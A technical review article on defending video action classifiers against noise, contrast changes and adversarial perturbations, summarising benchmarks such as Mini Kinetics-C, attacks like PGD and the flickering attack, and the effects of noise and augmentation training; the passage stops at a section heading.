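# Defending video classifiers against contrast, noise and adversarial perturbations

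## Video classifiers, input perturbations and how robustness is measured

Video classification assigns a label to a video, most often the name of the human action it shows. Neural networks do this well on clean footage, and their labels feed into content moderation, sports analytics, medical video analysis and recommendation systems. In use, these networks often receive worse footage than they were trained on. Dim rooms add sensor noise, flat light lowers contrast, and a poor connection drops data from the stream. An attacker can also compute pixel changes designed to make the system fail, which may be too faint for a viewer to notice.

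A classifier is robust to the extent that it keeps its accuracy under such changes. Researchers have tried to improve robustness in four main ways: training the model on altered video, training it on attacks computed against it, cleaning the video before the model receives it, and adjusting the trained model as test videos arrive. The results are hard to compare. In *VCR-Bench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences for video classifiers, Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) warn that reported robustness can depend as much on the choice of protocol as on the model's behaviour.

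### From clip to label

A classifier works on a clip, a short sequence of frames that software samples from the video, usually at even spacing. The software resizes and crops the frames, rescales the pixel values and stacks the frames into an array of size T × H × W × C, where T is the number of frames, H and W are their height and width in pixels, and C is the number of colour channels (three, for red, green and blue). The I3D network that Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) attacked in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* takes 90 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, or about 13.5 million numbers. Three smaller networks in the same study take 16 frames of 112 × 112 pixels, or about 600,000 numbers. The network turns the array into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. If the software samples several clips from one video,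 it combines their scores into a single label.

Most of the networks belong to one of three families, the first of which is 3D convolutional networks. A convolution slides a small filter across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A 3D filter also extends over several frames, so it can respond to motion. C3D learned such filters directly from video, which is hard because there are many weights to fit. I3D starts from filters already trained on photographs and "inflates" them along the time axis. R(2+1)D splits each 3D filter into a spatial part and a temporal part. SlowFast runs two branches in parallel, one at a low frame rate and one at a high rate.

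Frame-based networks need less computation. They apply an ordinary image network to each frame and add a module that combines the results over time. TSN divides the video into segments and pools the evidence from them, while TSM passes some of each frame's features to neighbouring frames. Video transformers, the third family, cut the frames into patches and use self-attention to weigh each patch against others. TimeSformer applies self-attention separately over time and space. Newer transformers such as VideoMAEv2 first learn from unlabelled video by filling in hidden parts.

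Four public datasets recur in the experiments. UCF101 has 13,320 videos of 101 actions. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, trained on 9,537 and tested on 3,783. HMDB51 has about 7,000 videos in 51 classes. Both datasets are small, but researchers still use them. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) ran their attacks on both in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*. Kinetics-400 is much bigger, with 400 actions and, according to *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2021), 240,000 training and 20,000 validation videos, each six to ten seconds long. Something-Something v2 has 168,000 training and 24,000 validation videos, each three to five seconds long.

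The two large datasets, Kinetics and Something-Something v2, test different abilities. In Kinetics, the background reveals much about the action. A swimming pool, for example, strongly suggests swimming. Something-Something v2 has less informative backgrounds, and its labels depend heavily on the order of events, such as whether an object is pushed to the left or to the right. A perturbation that disrupts motion but leaves the background intact should therefore reduce accuracy more on Something-Something v2, and a defence that works on one dataset may not work on the other.

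### The average case and the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, drew a distinction for photographs that work on video has kept. Let f be the classifier, x the input and y its true label. Corruption robustness is an average:

E over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Here c is a corruption such as fog or sensor noise. Each corruption counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the world, and none of them depends on f. Adversarial robustness is a minimum:

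min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of P( f(x + δ) = y )

In this formula, δ is a perturbation that the attacker may tailor to f, and ε is a small limit on its size. Taken literally, the formula uses the same δ for all inputs. In most experiments, the attacker instead computes a new δ for each video. This attack is stronger, and it is what researchers usually mean by the worst case.

Benchmarks test robustness on a sample of corruptions because they cannot cover every kind that occurs in nature. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. Yi and colleagues chose 12 types for video, including some that arise in transmission, such as packet loss. They summarised the results as mPC (mean accuracy over all types and severities) and rPC (mPC divided by accuracy on clean videos). *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) still uses this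 method, testing video models on Something-Something v2 with six corruption types at severities 1, 3 and 5.

Such an average depends on which corruptions it includes, and adding a few mild ones raises most models' scores. A high average can also hide a complete failure. A model that scores 100% on eleven corruptions and 0% on the twelfth would still average about 92%.

### Noise, brightness and contrast

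Three simple formulas describe the changes that matter most here, where x is a pixel's value before the change and x′ is its value after.

- Additive noise: x′ = x + n, where n is a random number, fresh for every pixel, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
- Brightness shift: x′ = x + b, with the same b for every pixel.
- Contrast scaling: x′ = m + c(x − m), where m is the mean brightness of the frame.

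Contrast scaling moves every pixel towards the mean when c is below 1, producing a uniform frame at c = 0, and away from the mean when c is above 1. After any of these changes, the software clips the result to the valid range, which is 0 to 255 for ordinary video. Hendrycks and Dietterich associate Gaussian noise with low light, brightness with the strength of daylight, and contrast with the lighting and the colour of the object.

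Two experiments on "contrast" may not have applied the same change. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, computes a separate mean for each colour channel, so reducing contrast fades a frame towards its own average colour. The contrast function in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color* uses a single mean from a greyscale copy of the frame, so the frame fades towards neutral grey. Definitions of brightness differ more than definitions of contrast. PyTorch multiplies every pixel by a factor instead of adding a constant. This also scales the differences between pixels, so darkening a video this way lowers its contrast too.

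### Attacks within a budget

An attacker with no limits could simply replace the video, so the worst case only means something once there is a rule about how large the change may be. The usual rule is the ε-ball:

B = { δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

The subscript p determines how the size of δ is measured. The most common choice is p = ∞, for which the size is the largest entry of δ. Every colour value of every pixel in every frame may then change by up to ε at the same time, so the "ball" of allowed perturbations is shaped like a box. A standard budget is ε = 8/255, or eight grey levels on the 0–255 scale. Plinskiy and colleagues still use it for their white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model.

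Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack inside this box, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. It relies on the loss L, a number that grows as the network's score for the true label falls. The gradient of L with respect to the input indicates, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

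δ = ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(x), y) )

One gradient computation is enough to find small pixel changes that can change a classifier's label. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small changes can work using a linear score, which is a weighted sum of the inputs. If there are n inputs and the weights have average magnitude a, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·a·n. Because n can be in the millions, the score can change a lot even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

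Random noise of the same size does not add up in this way because its effects on the score mostly cancel. Its expected effect is zero, and its typical effect grows only with the square root of n. For an I3D clip that square root is about 3,700, so in a linear model with weights of equal size, the computed perturbation would have roughly 3,700 times the effect of random noise with the same strength per pixel. Real networks are not linear, so the true ratio will differ, but experiments support the direction of the argument. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on randomly perturbed images of handwritten digits and another on FGSM images. The network trained on random perturbations misclassified 86.2% of new FGSM images, only slightly better than the 89.4% for a network trained without perturbations, while the network trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9%.

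FGSM takes the gradient at the clean input and trusts it across the whole box. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, recomputes the gradient after every small step:

δᵢ₊₁ = Π( δᵢ + α · sign( ∇ L(f(x + δᵢ), y) ) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection that returns the perturbation to the ball. For p = ∞ it just clips each entry to the interval from −ε to ε. The attacker usually begins at a random point in the ball and may repeat the search from several starting points. Mądry and colleagues did so 100,000 times for each of a handful of small images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand the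 others as well. (Their method of training on such perturbations, adversarial training, became a defence in its own right.)

The step size α of a PGD attack on video needs careful tuning, because a badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Kinfu and Vidal attacked a 3D convolutional network on UCF101 and found that only a narrow range of α gave the strongest attack, about 1.8 for a budget ε of 8 and about 1 for a budget of 4. Much smaller steps produced a very weak attack. From α = 2ε upwards, the loss no longer changed with α. A step that long takes any entry to the edge of the allowed range or past it, and the projection then returns it to the edge, so a larger step has the same effect.

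Both methods need the model's gradients, so they are white-box attacks. A black-box attacker cannot access the gradients and instead either queries the model many times or computes the perturbation on a substitute model, in the hope that it also fools the target model. If a defence processes the video before classification, a fair test also includes an adaptive attack, which targets the defence and classifier together.

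### Why the ε-ball leaves out ordinary contrast changes

Halving the contrast of a frame with mean brightness m = 120 moves a pixel of value 200 to 120 + 0.5 × (200 − 120) = 160. This change of 40 grey levels is five times what a budget of 8/255 allows, yet most viewers could still easily recognise the action.

Scaling contrast by a factor c around the mean m changes a pixel of value x by |1 − c| × |x − m|, so the pixel furthest from the mean changes most. If this frame's pixels span the full range from 0 to 255, that pixel is white, 135 levels above the mean. To keep its change within 8 levels, the contrast can fall by at most 8/135, or about 6%.

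Corruption benchmarks go far beyond that. The software library YAMLE contains code adapted from Hendrycks and Dietterich's image benchmark. The table gives YAMLE's settings for contrast and Gaussian noise on larger images, converted to grey levels for the example frame.

| Severity | Contrast factor c | Shift of a white pixel (m = 120) | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 81 | 20 |
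| 2 | 0.30 | 95 | 31 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 108 | 46 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 122 | 66 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 128 | 97 |

Even the mildest contrast setting changes the white pixel by ten times the 8/255 limit, and the mildest noise changes about 70% of pixel values by more than eight levels. A proof that a model withstands every perturbation within 8/255 would cover a 6% loss of contrast in this frame, but not a 60% loss. Robustness within a small ε-ball is therefore weak evidence of robustness to ordinary contrast changes.

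Robustness to contrast changes does not imply robustness to adversarial perturbations either. A contrast benchmark tests only a few changes, each of which alters all the pixels in a frame by the same rule. An attacker can choose any pattern within the per-pixel limit, so a model that handles every contrast setting in the table can still misclassify a video when no pixel has changed by more than eight levels.

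### The flickering attack

Some attacks look like changes in lighting. The flickering attack of Pony and colleagues adds a single colour offset to all pixels in a frame and varies it from frame to frame. This is the brightness shift x′ = x + b with a separate b for each frame and colour channel, chosen by an optimiser. A clip of T frames therefore has 3T values to optimise. For a 90-frame I3D clip, that is 270 values, compared with 13.5 million for an attack that can change every pixel separately.

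The optimiser minimises the sum of three terms. The first is a loss that reaches zero once a wrong class outscores the true one by a set margin. The second penalises "thickness", the mean squared size of the offsets. The third penalises "roughness", which combines the squared difference between consecutive offsets with the squared change in that difference, and so discourages both rapid flicker and sudden spikes. Roughness affects how noticeable a perturbation is more than thickness does. On a clip of a juggler, Pony and colleagues computed one perturbation with minimal thickness (2.97% of the pixel range on average) and another with minimal roughness (7.45%). The second was less noticeable, although its offsets were more than twice as large.

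With offsets computed separately for each video, the flicker attack changed I3D's label on every Kinetics video tested, at an average thickness of 1.0% of the pixel range, or about two and a half grey levels. A universal version, which uses one flicker pattern for all videos, needs larger offsets. It fooled I3D on 93.0% of videos with offsets of up to 20% of the range.

Any strong flicker might do as much damage, so Pony and colleagues also tested random ones. Offsets drawn uniformly between the smallest and largest values of the universal pattern fooled I3D on 32.1% of videos. A shuffled copy of the pattern, which reassigns the same offsets at random across frames and colours, is a better control, and it fooled I3D on 42.0%. The universal pattern's further 51 points must come from how the offsets are arranged, since their sizes are identical. With a cap of 5% the gap was smaller, 26.2% against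 11.9%, but the optimised pattern's fooling rate was still more than double.

These results also show that a single budget suits different attacks poorly. A cap of 5% is about 13 grey levels and a cap of 20% is 51, so the universal patterns can go well beyond the customary 8/255. Flicker probably needs the extra amplitude because it applies a single offset to a whole frame, so it can exploit only the sum of the gradients over all pixels, in which positive and negative values partly cancel.

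The attack also works in a physical room. Pony and colleagues first trained a universal pattern that does not depend on when the clip begins. This constraint lowered the success rate on I3D from 93.0% to 83.1%. They then controlled a coloured LED bulb over Wi-Fi to light a room with an adversarial pattern while a person performed actions in front of a camera. In one recording, which used a pattern tailored to the scene, I3D's label changed from "ironing" to "drawing" shortly after the flicker began, with a delay while the 90-frame clip filled up. People in the room can see the universal pattern, but they may think the lamp is faulty.

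### Accuracy, attack success and a ceiling

Three figures summarise most experiments on attacks. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test videos that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack success rate, or ASR, covers only the videos that the model classified correctly to begin with, and is the share of those on which the attack succeeds. If any wrong label counts as a success, and if a video that the model misclassified from the start counts as a failure, the three are tied together:

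robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

A model can therefore have a low ASR and still have unimpressive robust accuracy. Plinskiy and colleagues attacked VideoMAEv2 and the older TSM on 100 videos from Kinetics-400. VideoMAEv2 had a clean accuracy of 84.1% and an ASR of 66.0%, which leaves a robust accuracy of 28.6%. TSM had a clean accuracy of 63.1% and an ASR of 54.9%, which leaves 28.5%. TSM is more robust by ASR, but the two models have almost the same robust accuracy because TSM classified fewer videos correctly before the attack. The equation linking ASR and robust accuracy can fail for targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong label, because a video that ends up with some other wrong label may lower robust accuracy without counting as a successful attack.

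True worst-case accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. A video counts towards worst-case accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every perturbation in the ball. Every ball includes the zero perturbation, which leaves the video unchanged, so any video the model misclassifies without alteration also counts as a worst-case error. Worst-case accuracy also cannot rise as the budget ε grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Accuracy on corrupted video can exceed clean accuracy. For example, a model trained only on foggy scenes may well do better in fog than in clear air.

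Published accuracy under a particular attack is at best an upper estimate of worst-case accuracy, because an attack is a search and can miss perturbations that would fool the model. It can even exceed clean accuracy, for instance when a perturbation happens to push a misclassified video back to its true label. Such a result points to a weak attack or a mismatch in the evaluation, such as different test videos for the two figures. Evaluators can keep these accidental corrections from raising robust accuracy by counting every video that the model misclassified before the attack as a failure.

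If a defence processes the video before classification, worst-case accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy of the defence and classifier together on unaltered video, which Plinskiy and colleagues call defended clean accuracy. For example, if a filter lowers accuracy on unaltered video from 80% to 70%, worst-case accuracy is at most 70%, however well the filter removes perturbations.

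## Training on noisy and low-contrast video: the Mini Kinetics-C experiments

In 2021, Yi and colleagues tried to defend video classifiers against poor footage by training them on poor footage, and it mostly failed. Training on random noise made a network much more accurate on noisy video but less accurate on almost everything else, especially low-contrast and foggy video. Training on low contrast reduced accuracy on clean video by more than a third. These losses are probably partly due to the training data, which seems to have included no clean videos.

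### Twelve corruptions at five severities

To limit computation, Yi and colleagues picked 200 of the 400 Kinetics classes at random, and 87 of the 174 in Something-Something v2. They then created Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C by making 60 corrupted copies of each validation set, one for every combination of 12 corruptions and five severities. Six corruptions affect each frame separately: shot noise (the grain that comes from light arriving as discrete photons), rain, fog, contrast, brightness and saturation. The other six depend on sequences of frames: motion blur, a changed frame rate, two modes of H.265 compression, bit errors and lost packets. Later papers, such as *Temporal Coherent Test-Time Optimization for Robust Video Classification* (2023), used the two datasets to test methods that adapt a trained model to degraded video.

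A model's accuracy on one corruption, such as its "contrast accuracy", is its average over all five severities. Yi and colleagues rank models by mPC, the mean accuracy over the 12 corruptions. They supplement it with rPC, which is mPC divided by clean accuracy, to separate robustness from generally good performance.

The networks were first trained only on clean video, using 32-frame clips. The table gives some of the results on Mini Kinetics-C, in per cent. 3D ResNet-18 is a small 3D convolutional network, and TAM is a frame-based network.

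| Model | Clean | Shot noise | Fog | Contrast | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 70.5 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 57.7 | 81.8 |
| 3D ResNet-18 | 66.2 | 47.7 | 40.5 | 43.0 | 53.3 | 80.5 |
| SlowFast | 69.2 | 33.4 | 40.7 | 46.5 | 54.3 | 78.5 |
| TAM | 66.9 | 47.6 | 35.8 | 38.2 | 50.8 | 75.9 |
| TimeSformer | 82.2 | 74.7 | 55.3 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 86.9 |

Contrast and fog corruptions each lowered I3D's accuracy by about 24 points, while a changed frame rate lowered it by less than two. Sensitivity to noise varies far more between networks. SlowFast lost over half its accuracy under shot noise, while TimeSformer, a transformer and the strongest model in the group, lost only 7.5 points. But TimeSformer was still vulnerable to washed-out pictures, losing about 20 points under contrast and 27 under fog.

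On Mini SSV2-C, where labels depend more on motion, rain harmed several networks more than any other corruption did. TAM's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 19.2% under rain, while I3D's fell from 58.5% to 46.3% under contrast. Yi and colleagues suggest that rain destroys more temporal information than contrast does. The effect of rain also varied by network, with TimeSformer losing only eight points.

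### Training on Gaussian noise

For photographs, adding Gaussian noise to the training images was already a common way to improve robustness. Yi and colleagues did the same with 3D ResNet-18, using noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 or 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do at this stage, that is about 26 or 51 grey levels. These are the results on Mini Kinetics-C:

| Test video | Trained on clean video | Trained with σ = 0.1 | Trained with σ = 0.2 |
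|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.2 | 63.6 | 57.8 |
| Shot noise | 47.7 | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| Rain | 45.8 | 50.6 | 46.6 |
| Fog | 40.5 | 28.7 | 14.0 |
| Contrast | 43.0 | 28.2 | 16.9 |
| Motion blur | 53.4 | 45.4 | 37.2 |
| mPC | 53.3 | 50.1 | 43.8 |

Training with noise of σ = 0.1 raised the network's accuracy by 14 points on shot noise and lowered it by 15 on contrast. Accuracy also rose on rain, which like shot noise scatters small bright marks over the frame, but fell on the other ten corruptions. Fog, contrast and motion blur account for most of the loss. Accuracy under brightness changes fell by only 2.5 points, about as much as on clean video. The network trained with σ = 0.2 did worse than the σ = 0.1 network on clean video and on all 12 corruptions.

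Results on Mini SSV2-C were similar. With σ = 0.1, accuracy under shot noise rose from 34.1% to 43.9%, accuracy under contrast fell from 42.9% to 26.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 53.0% to 47.5%.

Yi and colleagues conjecture that the cause is temporal. The noise differs in every frame, so it adds changes over time that are unrelated to the action and may obscure the real motion. They did not test this. A fairly easy test would be to add the same noise pattern to every frame of a clip, which degrades each frame just as much but adds no flicker. If the conjecture is right, a network trained on such clips should lose less accuracy.

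The paper's results support the conjecture weakly at best. If noise mainly damages motion cues, it should reduce accuracy more on Something-Something v2 than on Kinetics. With σ = 0.1, clean accuracy fell by 10% of its original value on Mini SSV2 and by 4% on Mini Kinetics. But with σ = 0.2, the drops were nearly equal, at 14% on Mini SSV2 and 13% on Mini Kinetics.

### The same loss appears in photographs

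Noise training can also lower contrast accuracy on still images, so the contrast loss on video does not need a temporal explanation. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained image networks with noise of varying strength on every picture. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results: the networks did better on noise and blur but significantly worse on fog and contrast changes.

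Yin and colleagues offer an explanation based on spatial frequency instead. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that vary slowly across the frame to fine ones that vary from pixel to pixel. Natural images have most of their energy in the coarse patterns, while Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across all of them, so it obscures the fine patterns most. A network trained on noise learns to ignore fine detail and rely on coarse structure, which fog and contrast changes alter most.

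Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. When they added noise restricted to the coarsest patterns, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one. The noise-trained network did far better on fine-grained noise. They also found that putting a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network made it worse on fog and contrast but better on noise and blur, much as noise training does.

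The researchers report a result that their account doesn't explain. They trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same frequency content as fog. Matching the frequencies should have raised the network's accuracy on the most severe fog, but accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Real fog has structure that this noise lacks.

Motion blur is a second difficulty in applying the frequency account to video. Blur removes fine detail, so a network that ignores fine detail should cope with it better, and noise-trained image networks often do. But the accuracy of Yi and colleagues' network on motion blur fell from 53.4% to 45.4%. The frequency account therefore fits the losses on fog and contrast but not the loss on motion blur, which the temporal conjecture or some fault in the training recipe would have to explain.

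### Training on one corruption at a time

An operator who knows that a camera produces low-contrast footage could train the classifier on low-contrast video. Yi and colleagues tested this approach for each of the 12 corruptions, training a separate 3D ResNet-18 on 40 classes of Mini Kinetics with the corruption at severity 3. A network trained on clean video reached 78.9% accuracy on clean test video in this easier 40-class setting. The table compares it with five of the networks trained on a single corruption.

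| Corruption | Clean-trained network on this corruption | Specialised network on this corruption | Specialised network on clean video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 54.0 | 67.1 | 49.6 |
| Fog | 39.0 | 55.7 | 41.6 |
| Brightness | 70.0 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| Saturation | 66.5 | 68.5 | 75.4 |
| Shot noise | 57.4 | 73.6 | 71.5 |

Contrast training raised accuracy on contrast-corrupted video by 13 points but lowered clean accuracy by 29. Brightness training gained 4.3 points and lost 7.7 on clean video, while saturation training gained 2.0 and lost 3.5. Contrast training therefore lost about 2.2 points of clean accuracy per point gained, compared with about 1.8 for each of the other two. Brightness and saturation training had smaller clean losses mainly because those corruptions affected the network less to begin with. Shot noise training had a much better tradeoff, losing less than half a point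 of clean accuracy per point gained.

The losses in accuracy are also roughly symmetric. The clean-trained network scored 25 points lower on low-contrast video than on clean video, and training on low-contrast video lowered accuracy on clean video by 29 points. For fog the two figures are 40 and 37, and for brightness 9 and 8. A network seems to do badly on whichever kind of video it has not seen, largely regardless of which kind people consider normal. Noise is an exception. The clean-trained network lost 21 points on noisy video, but training on noisy video lowered accuracy on clean video by only 7, perhaps because a network that has learned to recognize what is in a noisy picture can still do so when the noise is absent.

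Little of the benefit carried over to other corruptions. Contrast training barely changed fog accuracy (38.9% against 39.0%), although both corruptions wash out the picture. Shot-noise training again lowered contrast accuracy, from 54.0% to 44.2%. Nine of the 12 specialised networks had a lower mPC than the clean-trained one. Two scored higher, one trained on bit errors and the other on compression to a target bit rate, but the gains were less than a point and could be chance.

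### Were there clean videos in the training set?

Yi and colleagues probably didn't include clean video in the training data. They write that they applied the corruption to each video, and they don't mention leaving any clean. The contrast-trained network also scored 17.5 points higher on low-contrast video than on clean video, which would be very odd if it had trained on clean copies as well.

If so, the experiment measured the effect of replacing normal video with low-contrast video, whereas engineers normally augment data by adding altered copies to the clean ones or by randomly varying contrast around its normal value. The fall from 78.9% to 49.6% would then be the result of training without any normal-contrast video, and it is little guide to how large the fall would be with a mixed training set.

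Evidence from photographs suggests that training on a mix of clean and noisy clips would reduce accuracy far less. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) added noise to only half of each training batch to protect clean accuracy. Their noise had σ = 0.5, two and a half times the heavier setting in the video experiment. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%, while average accuracy on the corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Contrast accuracy stayed at 39% and fog accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, so noise training still didn't help with either, but it no longer caused the large losses that Ford and colleagues had seen.

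The clean half of the batch may not account for all of this, because no experiment here changes only the share of clean data. Rusak and colleagues also started from a network already trained to classify clean photographs, and their results were worse when they trained from scratch. Their network and noise schedule differed from those of Ford and colleagues too. Still, the obvious next step for video is to fine-tune a clean-trained network with noise or low contrast on half the clips. The large losses that Yi and colleagues reported should not count against this method until somebody has tried it.

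*RobustGait* (2025) suggests that making even half of the training data noisy may be more than necessary. It studies a related task, gait recognition, which identifies people from silhouettes of how they walk. Training on silhouettes extracted from damaged video improved robustness but slightly reduced clean accuracy, and the gains levelled off once about 25–30% of the training data was noisy.

### How rPC can reward a worse model

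The contrast-trained network was less accurate than the clean-trained one on both clean and corrupted video. Its mPC was 47.5%, against 65.8%. Excluding contrast, the one corruption it had trained on, its average over the remaining 11 was 45.7%, against 66.9%. Its rPC was higher, at 95.8% against 83.4%, which taken alone would wrongly suggest a large gain in robustness.

Contrast training raised rPC, the ratio of mPC to clean accuracy, because it cut clean accuracy by 37% and mPC by only 28%. The fog-trained network is a more extreme case, with an rPC of 100.5% and an mPC of 41.8%. Random guessing among the 40 classes would score 2.5% on both clean and corrupted video, giving an rPC of 100%.

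Small errors can also change whether rPC appears to rise or fall. For the clean-trained 3D ResNet-18 on Mini SSV2-C, Yi and colleagues report an mPC of 42.6% in one table and 40.8% in another. The 12 individual figures average 40.8%. With 40.8% as the baseline, noise training at σ = 0.2 raised rPC from 77.0% to 79.2%, but with 42.6%, rPC fell from about 80%. mPC dropped by at least four points with either baseline, so the practical conclusion is the same, which is why mPC and clean accuracy should be read before rPC.

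### A larger benchmark with no contrast test

Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues built a larger set of tests for *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (2023, first released in 2022). They applied 18 types of perturbation, each at five severities, to the full test sets of four datasets. The resulting datasets are Kinetics400-P, with about 1.6 million videos, UCF101-P, with about 340,000, HMDB51-P and SSv2-P. The perturbations cover noise, blur, compression, camera movement and changes to the order or timing of frames, but not contrast, brightness or fog.

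With A_c for accuracy on clean video and A_p for accuracy on perturbed video, both in per cent, the two robustness scores are:

absolute: γᵃ = 1 − (A_c − A_p)/100

relative: γʳ = 1 − (A_c − A_p)/A_c

The relative score simplifies to A_p/A_c. Averaged over all perturbations, it equals rPC and has the same weakness. The absolute score subtracts the number of points lost, but it is no more reliable, because a weak model has few points to lose. On Yi and colleagues' figures, contrast training would raise the absolute score from 0.87 to 0.98.

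In the benchmark itself, a pretrained network classified about twice as many noisy videos correctly as one trained from scratch, yet scored lower on both robustness measures. On HMDB51-P under Gaussian noise, the 3D convolutional network R3D had an absolute score (γᵃ) of 0.84 when trained from scratch and 0.63 when pretrained on Kinetics. The relative scores (γʳ) were close, at 0.38 and 0.36. Dividing 1 − γᵃ by 1 − γʳ gives the clean accuracy, roughly 26% for the network trained from scratch and 58% for the pretrained one. Their accuracies under noise were therefore about 10% and 21%.

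With that caution, the scores are consistent with Yi and colleagues' findings about noise and transformers. Under noise on Kinetics400-P, the four convolutional networks had relative scores between 0.53 and 0.62, while TimeSformer had 0.84 and MViT, another video transformer, had 0.91. Scrambling or freezing frames barely affected the six models on Kinetics, where all had relative scores of 0.93 or higher. On SSv2-P, the same kind of damage lowered SlowFast's score to 0.48 and TimeSformer's to 0.78, as expected, since that dataset's labels depend on the order of events.

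Schiappa and colleagues also trained on perturbed video, and their design was stricter in one respect. They trained on UCF101 with speckle noise, Gaussian noise and rotation at severities 1 to 3, then tested on other perturbations (shot noise, impulse noise, fixed rotation and shifts of the frame) at severities 4 and 5. ResNet50, a convolutional network, became more robust, but MViT did not.

They then tested the networks on UCF101-DS, a set of 4,708 YouTube clips with unusual conditions such as poor lighting, bad weather or odd camera angles. Here a score above 1 means that training on perturbed video helped. After training on noise and rotation, ResNet50 scored 1.16 and the small convolutional network X3D scored 1.25, but the transformer MViT scored only 0.08, a very large loss. A third convolutional network, listed as R2D1, scored 0.86, so even this small sample contains an exception to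 the pattern that convolutional networks gain and transformers lose.

Schiappa and colleagues say that their findings on training with perturbations differ from those of Yi and colleagues, but the two sets of results conflict less than this suggests. Yi and colleagues also found that training on noise helps against other noise. The large losses in their experiments were on fog and contrast, which the later benchmark, UCF101-P, does not include, so a network that had become nearly useless in fog could still do well on it.

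### What newer models add

Nobody appears to have repeated the noise-training experiment on a 2025 or 2026 video model and included contrast and fog in the tests, though recent work covers parts of the question.

Bastola, Luitel and colleagues (2026), in *RobustFormer*, tested VideoMAE, the predecessor of VideoMAEv2, on UCF101-P. Under noise it had an absolute score of 0.89 and a relative score of 0.81, above all the older models in their comparison. However, their figures for MViT and the convolutional networks are for models trained from scratch, and Schiappa and colleagues had already measured a higher relative score, 0.87, for a pretrained MViT. VideoMAE's scores are also inconsistent. A model's absolute and relative scores should always imply the same clean accuracy, but VideoMAE's scores for fixed rotation imply 31% and those for variable rotation imply 82%. The results are therefore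 weak evidence of how VideoMAE handles noise, and they do not show how training on noise would affect it.

Training on damaged inputs has recently reduced clean accuracy less than it did in 2021. *Bitstream Action Recognition is Byte Modeling* (2026) covers networks that read the raw bytes of a compressed file without decoding it into pixels. Training on corrupted bytes lowered clean accuracy only slightly and raised accuracy at every level of corruption. But the inputs were photographs of actions rather than video, and corrupting bytes is very different from lowering contrast.

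*Reliable Egocentric Action Anticipation via Temporal Reliability Suppression and Compositional Graph Decoding* (2026) is closer to video classification. Its task is to predict a person's next action from head-mounted camera video under six types of corruption. The method with the best average led on masked regions, frame jitter and a combination of corruptions, while a variant trained by randomly dropping frames led on noise, dropped frames and frozen frames. The paper's summary is that "No augmentation dominates every corruption", and Yi and colleagues found the same with much older networks.

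## Random brightness, contrast and colour changes during training

Engineers usually make new random changes to a training clip each time the network receives it, whereas Yi and colleagues trained on a single corruption at one severity. Most of these methods combine changes in brightness, contrast and colour with rotations and shifts of the frame, and they tend to raise accuracy on clean video. Their effect on noisy or low-contrast video is less certain because few researchers have measured it.

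### How a policy draws its changes

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduced the design of a random policy to two numbers, N and M. For each training picture, the software draws N operations from a list of 14, all equally likely, and applies them in turn at a shared strength M. Seven of the operations are photometric, meaning they change pixel values but leave objects where they are: brightness, contrast, colour (in effect saturation), autocontrast, equalise, posterise and solarise. Five move the picture: a rotation, two shears and two shifts. The other two are sharpness and "identity", which leaves the picture unchanged. For the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best setting was N = 2 and M = 9, which raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%.

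TrivialAugment (Müller and Hutter, 2021) has no settings to tune. It applies one operation to each picture, at a strength drawn at random from 0 to 30. In their experiments, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1%.

The wide version of TrivialAugment lets the contrast factor c range from 0.01 to 2, which extends below the harshest contrast setting in YAMLE's benchmark code, c = 0.05. If the strengths cover the range evenly, about a fifth of the contrast draws fall at or below 0.4, the benchmark's mildest setting. But contrast is one of 14 operations, so only about one picture in 70 loses that much contrast. Half of all pictures receive an operation that leaves brightness, contrast and colour largely unchanged.

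### Three ways to alter a clip

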